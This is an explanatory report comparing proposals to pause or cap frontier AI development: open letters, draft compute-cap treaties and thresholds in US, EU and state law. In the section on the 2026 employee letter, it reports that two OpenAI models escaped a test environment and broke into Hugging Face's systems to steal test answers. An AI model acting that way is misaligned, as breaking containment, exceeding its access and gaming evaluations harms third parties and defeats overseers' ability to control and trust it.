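Other groups made looser versions of the demand. On 20 October 2026 a campaign called Irreplaceable organised a walkout across the United States under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen, most of which work mainly on issues other than AI. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), protesters wanted a freeze on "rapid" development and more thoughtful regulation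 from Congress. People worried about jobs and people worried about extinction could both support that wording, but legislators would have to work out what it prohibits.

PauseAI remained small, and in a 2026 appeal for donations it warned that its money would last only until October. Anadolu reported in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* that hundreds of people nevertheless joined a London march by PauseAI's British branch in late November.

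### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's March 2023 letter would have stopped the next model at a few laboratories. The prohibition would last much longer, but it would let companies keep improving their models up to some point well beyond human ability.

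The statement has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, over twice as many as the 2023 letter, although 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists them alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and Meghan, and an adviser to the Pope. The notable signatories it lists include none of the AI company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did sign.

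According to the statement's preface, a superintelligence would be much better than every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's announcement requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet the second definition years before the first. Neither definition helps an official decide in advance whether to allow a particular training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a rule that might be usable, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it is much stricter than most of the statement's signatories probably had in mind.

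Russell played down the demand, saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Aviation and medicine have similar requirements, but the signatories used the word "prohibition", and their second condition has little to do with safety. The ban could remain despite scientific consensus because the public didn't want superintelligence. Neither condition comes with a measure, such as a vote or a share of experts, so governments would have to decide when both had been met. One of thezvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met them.

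Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign", because preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. He objected more to the condition that superintelligence be known to be safe before anyone builds it than to the ban itself. He doubted that much of today's research, including safety research, could continue under that condition. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the text as a call to stop AI altogether.

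Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child-labour law is far easier to carry out. Tegmark's example shows that a demand can be reasonable before it is precise, but it doesn't address Ball's worry about who would enforce the institute's demand.

In October 2025, thezvi replied to Krishnan that the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence for years, so by their own account the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This was a good answer then, but it became weaker nine months later, when Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If Zhao is right, the prohibition would now stop work that companies are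 doing or about to do.

### A request for the means to slow down

Zhao wrote this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

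The signatories wanted someone to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but left the decision to use them for later. Even if the government agreed to everything in the letter, nobody would have to pause or slow down. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for doing so together do not exist. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan, for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), that "they don't want a pause".

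Signatories of the new letter disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, commented that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. He had objected to the 2025 statement because it demanded an outcome without a workable method, and the new letter asked only for the method.

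The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence; and senior people from Google and Meta. They were a small minority of the staff. A tally quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists 546 people from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%). The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are rough, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the letter.

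OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had also used the phrase "at some point" in 2023, when it wrote about limiting the growth of compute, and three years later it still placed the moment in the future. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

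#### Too weak, too strong, or too convenient

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter but called it "decent by the standards of 2024". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, someone would close it, and nobody would begin by praising what it could do for commuters. He wanted the signatories to ask for an "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He thought better security and oversight would be useless against machines that were improving themselves. In the same post, thezvi preferred Soares's wording but thought too many people would have refused to sign a letter that used the word "stop". Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, complained that the letter neither described the tools nor offered evidence that would persuade a lawmaker.

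Opponents thought the letter went too far. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. His own chief scientist had signed the letter. Other opponents saw it as the start of an international tyranny. Four days earlier, companies including Nvidia and Amazon had published a letter defending models that anyone can download and warning against leaving advanced AI to a few providers. OpenAI later signed that letter too. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a pacing agreement would be harder to enforce if anyone with enough chips could take a strong published model and improve it.

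Many critics suspected self-interest. Huxiu reported the charge that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing ground. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, attacked both July letters from the left. Critics pressed the charge harder after 12 September, when Amodei went beyond the letter he had signed. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" of improving their models, though without halting training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that the industry should not be trusted to police itself.

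Critics can make this charge whether a company is ahead or behind, which makes it hard to test. A leader gains if new rules preserve its lead, but it also loses the most if it slows down and its rivals don't. A better test is whether a company accepts limits that someone else can enforce. Karpf's other objection, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), concerns enforcement. He noted that Amodei compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors, whose power comes from government penalties.

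### The demands compared

| Text | Actor addressed | Thing limited | Duration | Condition for resuming | Compute mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | All AI laboratories; governments if they fail to act | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None in the letter | Yes, but no threshold |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | None | None | No |
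| PauseAI, October 2024 version | All UN member states | Training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No end date | Proven safety and democratic control | Yes: 10^25 FLOP, as one of three tests |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Developing superintelligence | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Nothing yet; later, the pace of automated AI development | None | None | No |

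Of the five proposals, only PauseAI's contains a limit in FLOP. It is also the only one that did not need to attract signatures, and a specific number gives every potential signatory something to disagree with. Organisers can avoid this problem by calling for thresholds without giving a figure. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, for example, called for worldwide thresholds on training compute and a procedure to lower them as algorithms improve.

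The employees' letter also targets a different activity than a compute cap does. A company could keep every training run below a fixed size and still use thousands of copies of an existing model for AI research.

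## Proposals to cap training compute by international agreement

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He thought countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, but he did not say how high the ceiling should be. Later proposals put it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and some include draft treaties that cover who would set the limit, how countries would enforce it and when they could lift it.

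### A treaty with a number in it

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published one of the first full drafts of such a treaty in November 2023, after working on it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that countries ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved.

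The limit was strict even for 2023. It would have allowed GPT-3 with safeguards, but GPT-4, by the outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, used 22 times the limit. The ban also covers possession and use, with no exemption for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's letter had asked only that labs not train anything more powerful than GPT-4. A single H100, at the speed Meta measured, reaches the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so a doctoral student with one chip could come under the safety rules.

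A FLOP threshold adds to the open letters a limit that people can check before training starts. An inspector can compare the developer's estimate of a run's FLOP with the chips in the building. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, gives this as the main reason for counting FLOP. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but it may be too late to contain a dangerous model by the time anyone can measure what it can do. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed on a numerical limit in 1974, when they banned underground tests of bombs above 150 kilotons, which left little room to argue about what counted as a large bomb.

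A numerical cap also has to define which operations count. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most large training runs at 16-bit precision or lower, so a company could argue that little of its training counted toward the cap. Scher and colleagues' draft closes this gap by counting either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

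In their policy paper *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil described their proposed limit of 10^24 as roughly the size of ChatGPT and noted that the vast majority of AI development uses far less. They added that GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and that several leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few years. These reasons support a limit near the 2023 frontier, but they support 10^25 about as well as 10^24.

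Unlike Yudkowsky, they would let one international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), work above the cap under tight security. They argued that without rivals, it would have no reason to hurry. That addresses the race between developers, but if training a large enough model could kill everyone, who trains it makes little difference. MAGIC would also hold the most powerful AI in the world.

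In October 2024, Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build stable institutions and then a science of controllable AI. Its safety conditions concern what AI systems do as well as how large they are. For instance, nobody could use AI to improve AI or build a system capable of breaking out of its environment. A cap on training runs alone could not meet the condition on AI improving AI. In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) called the plan's conditions fairly costly and thought the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular.

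### Ceilings a thousand times apart

Anthony Aguirre proposes a far higher limit in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current version dates from March 2025. He wants to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, while still building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. In his example, the American president asks companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. In Grace's games, this kind of conditional restraint is the recommended strategy for a player who fears ruin but is not certain of it.

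Aguirre would also limit how fast a finished model can run to 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s. A data centre working steadily at that speed would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. He suggests building such limits into the chips, which would perform a fixed amount of work and then stop until a regulator renewed their licence, so the regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

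Al Ramiah and colleagues, including PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, do not set a cap for their Pause Button. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a common figure in regulatory proposals and as a level that would bring closer scrutiny. They also considered measuring memory speed and the connections between chips, but thought these too complex and variable for a clear trigger. Under their scheme, regulators could change the threshold quickly without new legislation, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

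| Proposal | Training banned | Training that needs permission or safeguards | Limit on speed | Separate limit on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | Above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | None | None |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | Above 10^27 FLOP | US licensing within about a year | 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | No figure of their own; 10^25 FLOP cited as typical | Left to an expert panel | None of their own; 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster cited as typical | None given |
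| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Above 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | None, but monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^23 FLOP |

A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses a thousand times as much compute as one of 10^24 FLOP. At the speed Meta measured, the larger run would take 290,000 H100s 100 days, while the smaller would take 290 H100s the same time. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion at the same prices.

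The proposed limits differ mostly because they would stop development at different points relative to existing models. Aguirre's ceiling is 26 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, so it would prohibit models that companies might build next but not today's products. He also relies on other measures below the ceiling, including strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the frontier, partly to leave a margin for better methods.

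That margin explains much of the difference. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. A high cap would therefore eventually allow the models it was designed to prevent, unless it was lowered. A low cap is more burdensome from the start, because it restricts universities and small companies and requires inspectors to find much smaller clusters. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

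### How the Scher agreement would work

Scher and colleagues drafted the most detailed of these proposals. They call its numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This is a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was released in December 2024 and was still near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so it chose a limit that would still be fairly safe after further progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a run at the limit could have matched V3 by late 2025, and by late 2026 could match a model that would have needed three times V3's compute in 2024. MIRI admits that it is gambling on 10^24 FLOP being too little for superintelligence. It compares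 this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake.

Scher and colleagues proposed monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before a run, the developer would hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the training facility. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident and models of that size had so far appeared harmless. The rule would still cover a lot of ordinary work. At Meta's measured speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 290 chip-days, so a European university with a modest cluster could need American and Chinese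 approval for a ten-day experiment. The technical body could make approval close to automatic for medical AI, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe.

Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement, but could not give them further training above 10^23 FLOP. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them, so no government could recall them all. It could still prevent large changes to them. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1% of the original training compute, which Heim and Koessler gave in 2024 as the usual size of fine-tuning, so it would rule out the much heavier post-training that has since become common. The limit applies to each run, and the definitions do not mention adding successive runs together, so a company might try to split a prohibited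 run into ten smaller ones.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor, and countries would have 120 days to find and move them. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming fast 8-bit arithmetic and efficient use of the chips. At the speed Meta measured, it would take 18 days and about five years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily exceed the 10^22 reporting threshold in secret, which they accept, but would need years to break the ban at 10^24. They also acknowledge that inspectors would struggle to find clusters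 this small, and that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. They also say the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The same rule could also stop the council from tightening them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

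A country that broke the rules, or never joined, could face sanctions and eventually sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities. Other members would promise not to retaliate for such strikes. The proposal turns Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres into a treaty article, with conditions on when an attack must end. Scher and colleagues included it openly because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it.

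The paper accepts that no government is ready to sign the agreement, so it outlines a staged path, presented as hypothetical and not as a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. The full agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated the ban and tested ways of checking compliance. Later stages cover work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, followed by its safe development.

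A gradual start is more realistic, and arms control has often worked this way, but it is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' argument against waiting. They argue that delay lets chips spread and allows companies to train models that are dangerous simply to run. Their draft agreement focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much. Within a year, employees of the leading companies were asking for ways to slow AI research done by AI. If existing models can already do such work, governments would have to police inference too, which Scher and colleagues say would require more intrusive measures.

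### Why a cap needs limits on research

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that algorithmic progress would keep improving models even under a cap below the amount of compute that developers commonly use.

Miotti proposed to keep lowering the limit as the compute needed for a given capability falls, but this becomes impossible over a long halt. If that compute fell threefold every year for ten years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^19, or half a day on one H100. The safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Governments would end up inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

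They therefore propose to restrict the research itself. They give two reasons besides the steady trend. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could undermine the agreement with little warning. Second, somebody might find a different approach to AI that needs few chips, which a limit on compute would barely restrict.

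The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across many scattered computers, or to avoid the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that is banned. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also be a better way to train a chatbot. The technical body would also have to decide what to do about safety research, because a scientist who works out how a model reasons may learn how to make it reason better.

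The plan presents its restrictions on research with the most reluctance, calling them "normally a bad idea" and defending them only as necessary. If the halt may have to last decades, it is difficult to see how the plan could leave them out. For a halt of two or three years, a government could reasonably set a low compute cap, reduce it once or twice and leave researchers alone.

### Liberty, lost benefits and concentrated power

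Scher and colleagues respond to concerns about liberty by arguing that few people would need to be monitored. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. They add that governments already restrict some research. Under a 1946 US law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. The United States also treated encryption methods as munitions until 1996.

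These precedents show that governments can pass such laws, but they are less reassuring about the effects. The American government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the nuclear secrecy law violates freedom of speech. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project, whereas companies and universities have published AI methods for years. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A small group may do the most important work today, but banning that work would give many others a reason to attempt it.

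The paper concedes that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and give up the American lead, but argues that people could still use existing models and develop specialised ones. That would preserve much of the present value of AI, but not the medical or scientific advances that stronger general models might bring. The agreement would also favour companies that already have strong models. A company that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could go on selling it for decades, while no competitor could legally use the same methods to train an equally capable one.

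Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, a risk they believe would be unacceptable in any other field. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who thinks safety research will advance mainly by studying stronger models, could accept every technical claim in their paper and still reject the treaty they propose.

Their most persuasive argument is about concentrated power. They admit that central registers of chips and the tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This comparison supports an agreement if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, governments would gain the new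 powers for little benefit.

The draft also concentrates power in the countries on its Executive Council, which can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. Those members would have to accept the new rules or leave. They could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling their large clusters and chip-making equipment, and they could still face attack if they then pursued superintelligence. These barriers would make signing close to irreversible for a middle-sized country, but Scher and colleagues think they are needed because one departure could restart the race.

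### What would lift a cap, and who decides

Most treaty proposals give much more detail about the restrictions than about how they would end. Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work.

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the agreement, and the United States and China would decide when to end it. They leave the details open but suggest waiting for several years of proven success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power.

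Finke assumes a compute cap like Scher's, with China and the members of NATO as signatories, and examines eight cases of earlier treaty-making, including the main nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate. None of these agreements set out conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

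Finke then compares possible conditions for raising the cap, mainly by whether each would track the real level of risk. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Several years without a serious AI accident would be encouraging, but would be weak evidence about the larger models still under the ban. Someone who wanted the ban to continue could also cause an accident deliberately. A council of experts could decide, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter, and would be reluctant to join if it could overrule them.

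In Finke's view, progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the risk best, but nobody knows how to turn that progress into a test. As an example of how a promising test can mislead, Finke describes testers with good incentives who spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

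Finke therefore recommends that countries impose the cap first and work out the conditions later. They would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would have five years to agree on them. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke bases the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on specific cuts. Unlike the convention, the proposal would apply restrictions from the beginning.

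Finke's proposal would also let a country leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. Miotti's treaty requires six months' notice. Scher and colleagues ask for a year because they worry more about a member leaving than about members falling behind an outsider. Under Finke's terms, a member could keep its chips and begin a large training run four months after announcing its departure.

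Finke gives the countries the final decision so that the new organisation cannot impose conditions that are too strict or too lax. But the agreement would end after five years unless the countries agreed on a proposal, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal until then. Under Scher's draft, the ban continues until both the United States and China agree to lift it, so either government could keep it in place indefinitely by refusing.

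## Compute thresholds written into law

Several governments have put compute thresholds into law, but only to trigger duties such as reporting and testing. None has enacted a compute cap like those in the draft treaties. The thresholds for the most powerful models are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States, which are ten and a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

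### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) sets three figures, which were to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own:

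- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of machines in one data centre

A company planning a model above the compute threshold had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The owner of a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power. These reporting rules did not give the government power to refuse a training run.

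The order doesn't explain its thresholds. By the outside estimate, 10^26 FLOP is about 4.5 times what GPT-4 used, so the main threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The 10^23 threshold is probably lower because a model trained on DNA or proteins can be far smaller than a chatbot and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. A well-equipped university could reach 10^23 FLOP, since it would take 29 H100s 100 days at the speed Meta measured.

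President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never voted on the thresholds, so Trump could remove them without legislation.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model gets this status if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and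 secure the models against theft. EU negotiators settled on the 10^25 figure in December 2023, when GPT-4 was probably one of very few models above it.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Notice can therefore be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the obvious approach is to present test results showing that the model is well behind them, which should get easier as the model ages.

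The provider estimates the compute itself, from either its chip usage or the model's design. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be slightly over the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the test: a model above that figure normally counts if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model mainly has to supply documentation. This figure is also only a guide, since a model that only transcribes speech can exceed it without being general-purpose. For a distilled model, the Commission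 also counts the compute that went into the original, so distillation is less likely to keep a model below a compute threshold.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale in the European market or have the model withdrawn from it. However, the act sets no upper limit on the size of a training run.

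### The fight over SB 1047

California came closest to attaching real restrictions to a compute threshold with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would not have needed official approval for a training run, so crossing the threshold would still only have triggered requirements.

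The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The fullest public debate yet about putting a compute threshold in a statute took place between the vote and the veto.

Newsom criticised the threshold in his veto message, writing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, had argued that summer that compute is a poor guide to risk in general. Newsom's point is a good one, but it supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. Biden's order had dealt with part of the problem by setting a second, lower threshold for biology, which SB 1047 lacked.

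He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. Ng and LeCun had objected to the 2023 letter on similar grounds. Supporters of SB 1047, including Hinton and Bengio, worried about abilities such as hacking, which a general model has whether its customer is a hospital or a games company.

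Start-ups and researchers feared that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which might affect only the largest companies in 2024, could eventually cover them too as chips got cheaper. Wiener added the $100 million test to reassure them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still thought the bill would hurt academics, because companies might stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI remained opposed and said that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government.

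### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto and Wiener built their findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the 10^26 compute threshold but dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing dangerous models, which suggests that the earlier bill's opponents had objected more to its duties than to the threshold.

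According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

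SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, so a company can't stay under the threshold by moving compute into post-training. It also covers a developer that has only started a training run, if it intends to cross the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as gathering evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

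New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and it banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But its drafters had left out some provisions of SB 1047 that critics disliked, including the "kill switch", as the National Law Review noted.

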